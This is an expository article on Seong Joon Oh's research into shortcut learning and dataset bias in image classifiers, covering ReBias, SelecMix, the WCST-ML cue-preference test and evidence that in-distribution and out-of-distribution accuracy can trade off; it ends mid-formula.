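# Seong Joon Oh's research on shortcut learning, dataset bias and fairness

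## What a shortcut is, and why ordinary tests miss it

Seong Joon Oh is a machine learning researcher and associate professor at KAIST AI in South Korea. Oh finished a doctorate on the privacy and security implications of computer vision at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in 2018, then worked at NAVER AI Lab for three and a half years. Since 2022 Oh has led the Scalable Trustworthy AI group, which moved from the University of Tübingen to KAIST in 2026. The group now works on what it calls knowledge-intelligence separation, which means keeping facts in external modules that people can inspect and edit, and leaving the reasoning to the model, so that developers can trace outputs to training data or remove a fact on request.

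The research on shortcuts started earlier, at NAVER, with a narrower problem. An image classifier often gets the right answer from something that tends to appear with the object, such as snow in pictures of snowmobiles. Oh co-wrote ReBias (2020), a method that trains a model to differ from a deliberately biased one, and a 2022 study that found networks prefer simple cues. A related paper on fair training, by Jung, Chun and Moon, shares a co-author with both but is not Oh's work.

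### Cues, signals and shortcuts

To build a classifier, developers collect images, label each one, and split the collection at random into a training set and a test set. They adjust the network until its outputs match the training labels, then measure its accuracy on the test set. Because the split is random, both sets come from the same source, so this score, called in-distribution accuracy, measures how well the network handles new images from that source.

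*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy example to show why such a score doesn't reveal which rule a network has learned. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three also pass a test on images with the same layout, so such a test can't show which one the network uses. The network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and label.

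A cue is a property of an input from which a model can predict the label, such as shape, size or position. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020), known as the ReBias paper, divides cues into two kinds. Signals are cues essential to the task, such as a frog's shape and skin pattern when the task is to recognise frogs. Other cues predict the label without being essential, which means that changing them leaves the true label the same. Many frog pictures show a swamp, for example, but a frog moved to a desert is still a frog. A non-essential cue that predicts the label in the training data, like the swamp, is a shortcut. Dataset bias is the correlation in the data between such a cue and the label.

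The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token that staff at one hospital placed in the picture. It could then use each hospital's pneumonia rate to predict reasonably well, while learning little about pneumonia itself.

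None of this need involve unfairness to people. A classifier that reads swamps instead of frogs wrongs nobody, while a face recogniser can fail one ethnic group simply because its training set holds too few of their faces, with no shortcut at work. Dataset bias and unfairness coincide when the non-essential cue is itself a demographic attribute, or stands in for one. In a model that screens job applications, gender may go with past hiring decisions and yet have no bearing on who can do the job; Bahng and colleagues use this very case as an example of a cue to remove. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) likewise counts gender and race among the spurious features that models exploit, with systematic errors on minority subgroups as the result. ("Spurious feature" is the more common name for a non-essential cue that a model can exploit.)

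### Three ways for test data to differ

Bahng and colleagues classify learning problems by whether and how the joint distribution of the signal $S$, the non-essential cue $B$ and the label $Y$ changes between training and test. Superscripts on these symbols distinguish training data from test data.

In the in-distribution case nothing happens to it:

$$p(B^{tr},S^{tr},Y^{tr}) = p(B^{te},S^{te},Y^{te}).$$

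A random split gives the training and test data the same distribution. In cross-domain generalisation, the joint distribution changes, and so does the distribution of the cue alone ($p(B^{tr}) \neq p(B^{te})$). One example is a model trained on frogs and birds in the wilderness and tested on frogs and birds indoors. The background is new at test time, but it did not distinguish the two animals during training.

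Cross-bias generalisation, the problem ReBias addresses, is nastier. Here $B$ and $Y$ depend on each other in the training data, and the dependence changes at test time:

$$p(B^{tr},Y^{tr}) \neq p(B^{te},Y^{te}), \qquad p(B^{tr}) = p(B^{te}).$$

The second condition distinguishes this case from the cross-domain one. The test set contains the same backgrounds as the training set, in the same proportions, and only their pairing with the labels differs.

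Suppose a training set has equal numbers of frogs and birds, with every frog in a swamp and every bird in the sky. One model uses only the background, predicting "frog" for swamp and "bird" for sky. Another uses only the animal's shape. Because shape is harder to recognize, this model is right 95% of the time, whatever the background.

| Test images | Background only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Frogs in swamps, birds in the sky | 100% | 95% |
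| Even mix of all four combinations | 50% | 95% |
| Frogs in the sky, birds in swamps | 0% | 95% |

The first row is the in-distribution test. The other two are cross-bias tests, since half of the backgrounds are swamp and half are sky throughout. The background model's accuracy is the share of test images that keep the old pairing. A developer who had only the first row would pick the background model for its higher score, even though it is the worse classifier.

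Real networks come close to this extreme. Bahng and colleagues put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and tied each digit to one colour in 99.9% of the training images. A network trained in the ordinary way, with no measure against shortcuts, scored 100% on test images with the same link between digit and colour. Its unbiased accuracy, measured on images with colours assigned independently of the digit, was 10.4%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten digits.

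The obvious remedy is to test on the missing combinations. This is easy with coloured digits, but with photographs somebody has to find or fabricate unusual images, such as frogs in the sky. Bahng and colleagues give that expense as the reason cross-bias generalisation is hard to measure. Most developers therefore still choose models by in-distribution accuracy and hope that it tracks the accuracy they want.

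### When the better score belongs to the worse model

There was evidence for that hope. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues reported that models with higher accuracy on in-distribution (ID) data also tended to have higher accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning test data from a different distribution. When they suitably rescaled the two accuracies and plotted them against each other, many models fell almost on a straight line, a pattern that became known as accuracy on the line. A large study by Florian Wenzel and colleagues in 2022 found a clear line on only some datasets, but no case in which models with higher ID accuracy did worse on OOD data.

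Teney, Lin and colleagues, including Oh, looked for such cases in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023). Their main experiment uses Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue. The task is to spot tumours, and the OOD images come from a different hospital. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten further seeds and one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models with ordinary training.

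They also wanted models that ordinary training would rarely produce. For these they trained 24 last layers $g_1,\dots,g_{24}$ side by side on the frozen features $h$ and added a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h), \qquad \lambda = 10.$$

Each gradient shows which features a classifier's output is most sensitive to. The penalty grows when two classifiers are sensitive to the same features, so minimising it pushes the 24 copies to rely on different ones. Repeating every run this way added 24,000 models.

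Among the ordinary models that shared a starting network, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy in nearly all cases. The effect was small, with the zoomed-in plots covering only two or three percentage points on each axis. The diverse models covered a much wider range of accuracies and showed a clearer pattern, in which OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak, then fell as ID accuracy kept rising.

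Earlier studies had not reported the falling pattern because they mostly varied the architecture and trained each model to the end, which samples only a small part of the possible models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and pooled all ten starting networks in one plot, the pattern disappeared. The points instead formed a vertical streak, with nearly equal ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy, as Wenzel and colleagues had found.

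The researchers then tested five more datasets with standard training methods and no diversity penalty, and four showed the inverse pattern to some degree. It was strongest on waterbirds, a synthetic set of two bird classes on two kinds of background, built much like the frog example. OOD performance there is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of class and background. For linear classifiers on frozen features, that accuracy runs from roughly 52 to 88%, while the plot's ID axis covers only about 87 to 97%. Abstracts of scientific papers, sorted into 172 categories and split by period, also showed a clear trade-off. For toxic internet comments, the trade-off was pronounced when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network and minimal when they retrained only the last layer. Yearbook portraits showed a small trade-off, only among the most accurate models, and hospital readmission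 records showed mostly the usual positive relation between ID and OOD performance.

A linear model is enough to produce the effect. In the paper's version, the non-essential feature equals the label plus noise, and the amount of noise differs between ID and OOD data. Suppose the label has mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has one such feature, with noise variance 0.1 in training. Least squares gives the feature a weight of 1/1.1, about 0.91, which reduces the expected squared error from 1 (always guessing the mean) to 0.09. If the noise variance rises to 4 in OOD data and the weight stays the same, the error becomes 3.3, worse than with no feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reports a matching result in a more general regression setting, where learning the spurious correlation can lower the ID test loss but does not help on data in which the two kinds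 of feature are independent.

Where the inverse pattern holds, selecting models by ID accuracy discards the best OOD models before anyone tests them. Teney and colleagues point to a 2023 benchmark in which every method was tuned for ID accuracy and reached 98 to 99%. The benchmark reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but the ID scores varied too little for one to be likely to show up. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several measures, including accuracy on more than one distribution.

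Some reviewers objected that the finding was unsurprising. Teney and colleagues concede that it is unsurprising in theory, but they reply in the supplement that misunderstandings of its implications keep appearing in the literature, which seems fair given the benchmark above. The more serious limit is that nobody knows how common the inverse pattern is. They examine only one dataset in depth, and they apply the diversity penalty only to last layers because of the computation required. The trade-off is also not a fixed property of the data, since on Camelyon17, methods that add knowledge about the task simultaneously beat the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in the experiment.

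### Later evidence

Work since 2025 has mostly strengthened the case, and has shifted some of the blame from the choice of models to the test data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions that a change in distribution must meet to reveal reliance on spurious features. When those conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still show the line, which suggests that a method can look robust on these datasets without having been tested for reliance on shortcuts.

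Averaging also hides failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard out-of-distribution test sets for subsets in which higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. They found such subsets across widely used benchmarks, sometimes covering more than half of the test set. A search for exceptions will always turn up a few, so it matters that these subsets can be large and that the images in them are related in content. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives a medical example in which some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second, even though their average accuracy there still looked high.

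The trade-off also appears in models that handle both images and text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two of them, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on sets with a growing share of examples that involve spurious correlations. Accuracy rose on unseen examples of that kind and fell on ordinary ones.

It is less clear what developers should use to select models instead. One idea is to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from unlabelled data. Developers most need such estimates when a dataset has strong spurious correlations between attributes and categories, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current estimators fail on these datasets. On subsets without such correlations, the same kind of estimator ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

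Another approach is to label the combinations in the validation data and average accuracy over them, so that rare ones count as much as common ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tried this with very few rare examples, only two per minority group in all but one dataset. The validation score consistently overestimated test performance, and on the harder datasets it sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. With two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a long enough search over settings will find a model that gets both right by luck.

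## Removing a shortcut by training against a biased model

Better test data can expose a shortcut, but developers still need a way to stop the network from learning it. Bahng and colleagues group the methods that predate ReBias by what they require. Some require an algorithm that separates the unwanted cue from the signal. Others require new data, either collected, such as photographs of frogs in deserts, or synthesised, for example by repainting photographs in other styles. A third group requires a label for the unwanted cue on every image, so that a penalty can make the predictions independent of the cue. These labels are realistic for some cues, such as a job applicant's gender.

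All of these methods have difficulty with texture. Convolutional networks, the usual kind of image classifier at the time, rely heavily on local patterns such as fur or water even though they could use shape. Texture and shape are hard to separate in a photograph, images with unusual textures are expensive to collect or fake, and labelling would require a list of every possible texture.

### A model that sees little but the shortcut

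ReBias relies on the fact that building a model that uses an unwanted cue can be easier than describing the cue. A convolutional network computes each feature from a patch of the image, called its receptive field. If the patch is small enough, the feature can capture a cat's fur but not its outline. Similarly, a video network that never relates one frame to the next can detect the pool in a swimming video but not the swimmer's motion.

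Bahng and colleagues call the set of such models $G$, and state two conditions for a good one, where $X$ is the input, $B$ the unwanted cue and $S$ the signal:

- **Recall:** for every joint distribution of $B$ and $X$, some model $g$ in $G$ satisfies $g(X) \approx p(B \mid X)$. Whatever texture turns out to be the shortcut, some model in the set can detect it.
- **Precision:** every $g$ in $G$ satisfies $g(X) \perp S \mid B$, where $\perp$ means statistical independence. For anyone who already knows the cue, the model's output carries no further information about the signal.

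They treat these conditions as conceptual tools and expect real sets of models to fall short of both, so ReBias penalises resemblance to the biased models rather than forbidding it.

### The penalty and the training loop

ReBias measures the resemblance between two models, $f$ and $g$, with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). Both models run on the same batch of images, and HSIC compares how similar each model's outputs are for every pair of images. It is high when the pairs for which $f$ gives similar outputs are also the pairs for which $g$ does. With a suitable similarity function (ReBias uses one that falls off with distance like a bell curve), HSIC's true value is zero exactly when the two models' outputs are statistically independent. It therefore also detects relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss.

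The full objective is

$$\min_{f}\Big\{\mathcal{L}(f)+\lambda\max_{g\in G}\big(\mathrm{HSIC}(f,g)-\lambda_g\,\mathcal{L}(g)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $f$ is the model the developer wants, $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss, and the weights $\lambda$ and $\lambda_g$ are both 1 in all the experiments. Each batch brings two updates:

1. Hold $g$ fixed and adjust $f$ to reduce its classification loss plus the HSIC penalty.
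2. Hold $f$ fixed and adjust $g$ to reduce its own classification loss while *increasing* HSIC.

The second update trains $g$ to match $f$ as closely as $g$'s small receptive field allows. If $f$ still depends on texture, $g$ can copy that part of its behaviour, and the next update of $f$ penalises that dependence.

A proof for linear models supports this approach. Let $f(x)=Ax+a$ and $g(x)=Cx+c$, and let the inputs be Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Then $f(X)$ and $g(X)$ are independent exactly when $A\Sigma C^{T}=0$, which means that their weight vectors are orthogonal under the inner product defined by $\Sigma$.

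Suppose an input has two coordinates, colour and shape, each with variance 1, and their correlation is $r$. The biased model $g$ reads only colour, so its weights are $(1,0)$. If $f$ has weights $(w_1,w_2)$, its covariance with $g$ is $w_1+r\,w_2$, which must be zero if the two are independent. When $r=0$, this means $w_1=0$, so $f$ ignores colour. When $r=0.9$, it means $w_1=-0.9\,w_2$, so the output of $f$ is proportional to shape minus 0.9 times colour, and $f$ still uses colour to subtract the part of shape that colour predicts.

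Biased training data resembles the second case, so complete independence can't be the goal. If digit and colour agree in 99.9% of images, any model that names the digits correctly will agree with a colour model on almost all of them. ReBias reaches 100% in-distribution accuracy on such data, so its penalty cannot have fallen to zero.

Bahng and colleagues have no theorem for non-linear models, which include every network in the experiments, and call the matter an open question. They show, however, that for a fixed $g$ and a single pair of images, reducing HSIC moves the images apart in $f$'s representation if they are unusually similar in $g$'s, and closer together otherwise. The two models therefore tend to ignore different things. The argument doesn't guarantee that $f$ will learn the signal rather than another shortcut that $g$ can't capture.

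### Coloured digits, and a baseline that moves

The main test uses Biased MNIST, the dataset of digits on coloured backgrounds described earlier. The target model has four layers of 7×7 filters, and the biased model has the same layers with 1×1 filters, so it processes one pixel at a time. Bahng and colleagues compare ReBias with ordinary training and several other methods, including RUBi, which also uses a biased model but only to give more weight to the images that model misclassifies.

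Chakraborty and Das (2021) reran the published code in *RC2020 Report*. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent from both papers, averaged over three runs. The correlation is the share of training images in which a digit has its assigned colour.

| Correlation | Ordinary: original | Ordinary: rerun | RUBi: original | RUBi: rerun | ReBias: original | ReBias: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
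| 0.999 | 10.4 | 10.17 | 13.7 | 10.36 | 22.7 | 21.11 |
| 0.997 | 33.4 | 48.55 | 43.0 | 35.49 | 64.2 | 61.99 |
| 0.995 | 72.1 | 73.04 | 90.4 | 65.81 | 76.0 | 75.79 |
| 0.990 | 89.1 | 88.05 | 93.6 | 84.41 | 88.1 | 87.61 |

In the original figures, ReBias roughly doubles the accuracy of ordinary training at the two strongest correlations. At 0.995 RUBi beats it easily, and at 0.990 even ordinary training is a point ahead of it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that Oh co-wrote, fairly credits ReBias with notable improvements "in some settings" and the best average. That average is 62.7%, narrowly ahead of RUBi's 60.2%. In a later experiment that Bahng and colleagues cite, changing only the optimiser raised the average by six points.

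Chakraborty and Das write that their results are within 1% of the original ones, but only four of the twelve pairs in the table are that close. At 0.995, RUBi scores almost 25 points lower than in the original, which makes it clearly worse than ReBias instead of clearly better. Ordinary training scores 15 points higher at 0.997. The ReBias figures agree best, to within about two points.

The change in the score for ordinary training matters most, because the claimed improvement is measured against it. The original 33.4% has a standard error of 12.1 points, so the three runs must have differed widely. With the rerun's baseline, the gain at 0.997 shrinks from 31 points to 13. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) reports 66.1% for ordinary training at that correlation and lists ReBias at 65.8%, which leaves no gain. (In its table, RUBi's scores at 0.995 and 0.997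 look like the original ones swapped.) The three papers give similar scores for ReBias at 0.997 but differ on whether that is an improvement over ordinary training. The rerun did reproduce the doubling at 0.999.

Chakraborty and Das also tried weaker correlations. At every level they tested from 0.99 down to 0.85, ordinary training scored higher than ReBias, but by less than half a percentage point. At 0.95 both scored about 97%. On this dataset, a few per cent of exceptions are apparently enough for an ordinary network to learn the digits.

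### Photographs and videos

For photographs, Bahng and colleagues used nine broad classes from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The model they wanted to debias was ResNet18, and the biased model was BagNet18, a variant whose receptive field is 43 pixels wide instead of 435. ImageNet has no texture labels, so they used an algorithm to group the images by texture and averaged accuracy over the combinations of texture cluster and class. Training against the biased model raised this substitute for unbiased accuracy from 88.8 to 90.5%.

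That gain is no larger than the standard error of the ReBias score, 1.7 points. In-distribution accuracy also rose, from 90.8 to 91.9%, so much of the improvement may have little to do with texture. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier networks got wrong, rose from 24.9 to 29.6%, which is somewhat better evidence. Training on repainted images didn't help on either measure, though it did best on artificially corrupted images.

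When Chakraborty and Das attempted the ImageNet experiment, the gradients exploded after the first epoch of ReBias training. Their graphics card could fit batches of only 16 images instead of 128, and the original researchers confirmed that HSIC needs large batches. This is plausible because HSIC compares pairs, and a batch of 128 contains 8,128 pairs while a batch of 16 contains 120. Chakraborty and Das tried adding up the gradients of eight small batches, but that still covers only 960 pairs.

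Batch size can't fully explain the failure. In the same rerun, BagNet18 on its own, which doesn't use HSIC, scored 79.9% in-distribution and 0% on the texture-balanced measure. Reweighting the same images should not reduce a model's accuracy from about 80% to zero, so the evaluation was probably broken too. The failed rerun shows that ReBias is hard to run on small hardware, but gives little evidence about whether the original gain was real.

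In the third experiment, Bahng and colleagues trained a network to recognize actions in videos from ten Kinetics classes, where the scenery often reveals the action. They tested it on Mimetics, in which mime artists perform the same actions without the usual scenery or objects. The biased model was a network that treats each frame separately. Accuracy on Mimetics rose from 18.9% to 22.4%, where random guessing would score about 10%. RUBi reached 13.4%, but its accuracy had also collapsed on ordinary Kinetics videos, so it is a weak baseline. Mimetics is tiny, with 713 videos in 50 classes. If the ten chosen classes are of typical size, the test set has about 140 videos, and the improvement is about five videos.

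### When the biased model sees too much or too little

Biased MNIST is close to ideal for the two conditions. A network of 1×1 filters can read the background colour perfectly, and its unbiased accuracy is 10%, so it picks up nothing useful about the digit. (In the rerun it reached 15.5% at a correlation of 0.85, perhaps because even single pixels reveal how much of the image the digit covers.)

It is much harder to build a model that captures only the bias when the bias is texture. By Bahng and colleagues' definition, a frog's skin pattern is signal, and a small-patch network can use the skin as easily as the swamp behind it. BagNet18 scores 65.9% on the texture-balanced measure, where guessing would give about 11%. That is 1.8 points below its in-distribution accuracy, a drop no bigger than ResNet18's. Either the texture clusters are crude or BagNet18 has learned a lot about the objects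 themselves. If it has, the penalty pushes the model being debiased away from good evidence as well as bad. The accuracies don't suggest that this did any harm, but they can't rule it out.

Recall can also fail because, as Chakraborty and Das point out, a model with a small receptive field won't capture a shortcut based on shape or on another object in the background. ReBias then doesn't penalize that shortcut.

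Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, studied what happens to shortcuts that aren't specified to a method in advance. They tested seven methods, including RUBi but not ReBias, mainly on a different, harder dataset that is also called Biased MNIST. It has seven unwanted cues, such as digit colour, texture and distracting shapes, each of which agrees with the digit in 70% of training images. Methods that received labels for one cue generally relied on it less, but still exploited the unlabelled ones. RUBi averaged 38.9% accuracy, below the 42.0% of ordinary training. ReBias probably has the same weakness, since choosing $G$ fixes in advance which cue is removed.

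One of their side results supports the idea behind ReBias that a model's architecture can determine which shortcuts it is able to take. Their network hardly used the digit's position until they added layers that encode coordinates. With those layers, the accuracy gap between usual and unusual positions grew from 2.2–8.7 points to 11.1–25.6.

Shrestha and colleagues also varied the validation data used to choose each method's settings. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with hair colour as the label, RUBi's accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, varied widely with that choice. ReBias has less room for such tuning because its two weights stay at 1, although designing $G$ already requires much knowledge about the test.

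### SelecMix: finding the exceptions

*SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which Oh co-wrote, does not use the specially designed biased model, so the developer no longer has to know what kind of cue is unwanted. Instead, the method assumes that networks learn the unwanted cue sooner than the signal.

An auxiliary network learns to place images with the same label close together. Early in training, it groups them by the easiest cue, such as colour. The loss function gives extra weight to pairs that are already close, which keeps the network grouping by that cue.

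Suppose most zeros are red and most ones are blue, and the current image is a red zero. SelecMix picks a partner for it in one of two ways, choosing at random for each batch:

- the image with the *same* label that the auxiliary network finds least similar, probably a zero in an unusual colour;
- the image with a *different* label that it finds most similar, probably a red one.

Either partner is likely to be an exception to the colour rule. SelecMix blends the two images, gives the partner at least half of the weight, and uses the partner's label:

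$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_k,\qquad \tilde{y}=y_k,\qquad \lambda\le \tfrac12.$$

This produces new exceptions without an image generator. The table compares accuracy in per cent when only 0.5% of the training images are exceptions.

| Dataset | Label and unwanted cue | Ordinary | ReBias | SelecMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit, colour | 35.7 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object, type of image damage | 23.3 | 22.1 | 38.1 |
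| BFFHQ | Age, gender | 56.2 | 56.8 | 71.6 |

ReBias keeps its lead on the digits as exceptions become more common. With 5% exceptions, it scores 96.9%, compared with 91.6% for SelecMix and 82.1% for ordinary training. ReBias therefore still helps on this version of the digits at a level where the rerun found no benefit. Hwang and colleagues attribute its success to BagNet, which is well suited to capturing colour and texture. That would explain the failure on faces, where small patches reveal little about gender. It explains the CIFAR-10 result less well, since blur and noise are visible in small patches.

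SelecMix assumes that networks learn the unwanted cue first. Hwang and colleagues say that this may not always happen, that developers can't tell in advance when it will, and that the method could make matters worse when it doesn't. The assumption holds by construction in their partly synthetic datasets, and they warn against reading the results as evidence of broad real-world use. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) similarly says that when a method amplifies bias in an auxiliary model, the final result depends strongly on how well that model captures the bias.

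Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, tested SelecMix on training data with no exceptions to the usual pairing. It scored 2.2% on coloured digits that broke the pairing, which is unsurprising, since the training data had no exceptions for it to find. Their own method scored 91.3%, but it uses outside knowledge from two pretrained models, one to name the attributes in each image and another to edit them.

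Their comparison also shows how much the results depend on when training stops. On Waterbirds, they first chose the SelecMix checkpoint by in-distribution accuracy. It correctly classified 54.7% of the images with unusual combinations of bird and background and 84.2% of those with usual ones. When they instead chose the checkpoint by accuracy on the unusual test images, as they say earlier papers had done, the figures became 83.7% and 27.9%. With two classes, 27.9% is far worse than guessing, so this model had mostly learned the background rule in reverse. Reporting only the 83.7% would have made it look like a success.

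Newer methods have overtaken ReBias even on its own dataset. At a correlation of 0.997, De Moura Matos and colleagues list 88.6% for SoftCon, a 2021 method that needs no labels for the unwanted cue. They list 90.8% for their own method, which uses such labels to prune an ordinary network. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% exceptions, they list ReBias at 43.4%, below ordinary training at 47.2%. These rankings may not hold on other data. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that methods' scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with their scores on NICO++, another popular benchmark.

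## Which cues networks choose when several work equally well

SelecMix assumes that networks learn the unwanted cue before the signal, and ReBias requires the developer to guess the kind of unwanted cue. Both would be safer if someone could predict which cue a network will use. Ordinary datasets can't show which cue a network uses when several work equally well, because their cues differ in how reliably they predict the label. If a network recognizes pictures of frogs by the swamp and ignores the frog, the swamp may have been the better predictor.

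Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, took that difference away. In their training sets several cues each predict the label perfectly, so any preference must have another source. (The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2022.)

### A card-sorting test for networks

The test is called WCST-ML, after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to see how easily a person switches from one sorting rule to another. It starts with a diagonal dataset, meaning training data in which the cues always vary together. Suppose there are three classes:

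| Class | Size | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | square | red |
| 2 | medium | triangle | green |
| 3 | large | ellipse | blue |

A network can classify all of these images correctly by size, shape or colour alone. If it then labels a small blue triangle 1, it used size; if 2, shape; and if 3, colour.

One image isn't enough, since a network may use different cues on different images. Scimeca and colleagues therefore test all the combinations. Let there be $K$ cues with $L$ values each, numbered so that value $i$ goes with class $i$ in training, and let $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ be an image with those values. The accuracy of a network $f$ for cue $k$ is

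$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f)=\frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K}\Pr\big[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K})=i_k\big].$$

This is the unbiased accuracy the network would have if cue $k$ were the true label. The example has 27 combinations, three of which appear in the training data. A network that classifies only by colour has a colour accuracy of 100%. Its shape accuracy is 9 out of 27, the share of combinations in which the shape and colour have the same number. In general, a network wholly biased to one cue scores $1/L$ on each of the others, because only one of another cue's $L$ values matches the value of the chosen cue.

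### Colour first, and ethnicity before gender and age

Scimeca and colleagues ran the test on two image collections. DSprites contains simple computer-drawn shapes, to which they added colour, giving four cues (colour, scale, shape and orientation) with three classes. UTKFace contains photographs of faces labelled by ethnicity, gender and age, and they reduced each label to two classes. They trained a feed-forward network with five hidden layers, a convolutional network called ResNet20, and a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. They trained each network ten times, from a different random initialisation each time.

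On DSprites all three networks preferred colour by a wide margin. The feed-forward network and the transformer used almost nothing else, and scored the predicted 33.3% on the other cues. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the cues, scale became the preferred cue.

On UTKFace no cue dominated in this way, but all three networks used ethnicity most, then gender, then age. Scimeca and colleagues link the preference for ethnicity to skin colour and call it alarming. If ethnicity and age both correlate with the label in a training set, a developer should expect the network to favour ethnicity.

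The face result is harder to interpret than the shape result. Each test uses two classes per cue, so it compares only two ethnic groups and two age ranges. If the age ranges meet at a cut-off, many faces lie close to it, and age becomes hard to learn partly because of where the cut-off is.

The networks classified diagonal images almost perfectly, but their accuracy for any single cue was too low to explain this. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. That is possible, but a mixture of the known cues would also explain the results. A network that took a majority vote of ethnicity, gender and age would classify every diagonal image correctly and score 75% on each cue, because the vote differs from a given cue only when the other two both differ from it.

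### How much room each cue takes up

To find out why networks tend to rely on colour, Scimeca and colleagues looked at parameter space, in which each point is one complete setting of the network's weights. Many points fit a diagonal dataset equally well, some by using colour and others by using orientation. If the colour points are far more numerous, training is more likely to end at one of them. Nobody can count the points, so the researchers made indirect measurements on ResNet20.

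One of these is the size of a cue's basin of attraction. Measuring it requires networks that use the unpopular cues, which training on diagonal data rarely produces, so the researchers trained one network per cue on all the combinations, labelled by that cue. They then shifted each network's weights by a random vector, trained it again from there for 50 epochs, and checked which cue it used. The size of the basin is the length of the shift at which the network stops using its original cue.

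Networks that relied on colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that relied on other cues gradually switched to colour. Colour had the largest basin, followed by shape, scale and orientation. For faces, the order was ethnicity, gender and age, although the face networks hadn't settled on a clear cue after 50 epochs.

The other measurement uses a path between two networks, for example one that goes by colour ($\theta_c$) and one that goes by orientation ($\theta_o$). Both have almost no loss on the diagonal data. The researchers connected them with a curve,

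$$\theta(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_c+2t(1-t)\,\theta_m+t^2\,\theta_o,\qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

and adjusted the middle point $\theta_m$ until the loss stayed near zero all the way along. Somewhere on the curve the network has to switch cues. On this path the switch came close to the orientation end, so colour networks occupied most of the curve. Between ethnicity and gender, ethnicity had the longer part.

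I consider the paths weak evidence, because lengths along a one-dimensional curve are a poor guide to volumes in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

The evidence from the flatness of the loss surface is also mixed. The surface is flatter around colour solutions than around orientation solutions, but on face images it is steepest around gender solutions, even though networks prefer gender over age.

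### The argument from complexity

Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking in three steps:

1. Some cues are simpler than others.
2. Simple functions fill more of parameter space than complex ones.
3. Training is therefore more likely to end at a network that uses a simple cue.

For the first step they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. They define the complexity of a cue as that of the simplest model that reproduces its labels with an error below some small $\delta$:

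$$K(p_{Y|X})=\min_{\mathcal{L}(f;X,Y)<\delta}K(f).$$

No algorithm can compute this quantity, so they used a parameter count instead. They trained ResNet20s of different widths on each cue and recorded the size of the smallest one that got its training error below 1%.

| Cue | Parameters needed | Preference rank (ResNet20) | Basin rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
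| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | over 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The parameter counts put the cues in the same order as the network's preferences. Four cues can be ordered in 24 ways, so the match is probably not luck, but it is one match on one dataset. A bigger problem is that the size of the smallest successful ResNet measures how hard a cue is for a ResNet. To that extent, the finding is that ResNets prefer cues that are easy for ResNets, which is useful but weaker than a claim about complexity in general.

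The second step comes from earlier theoretical work by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues. If someone picks a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function $f$ obeys roughly

$$p(f)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

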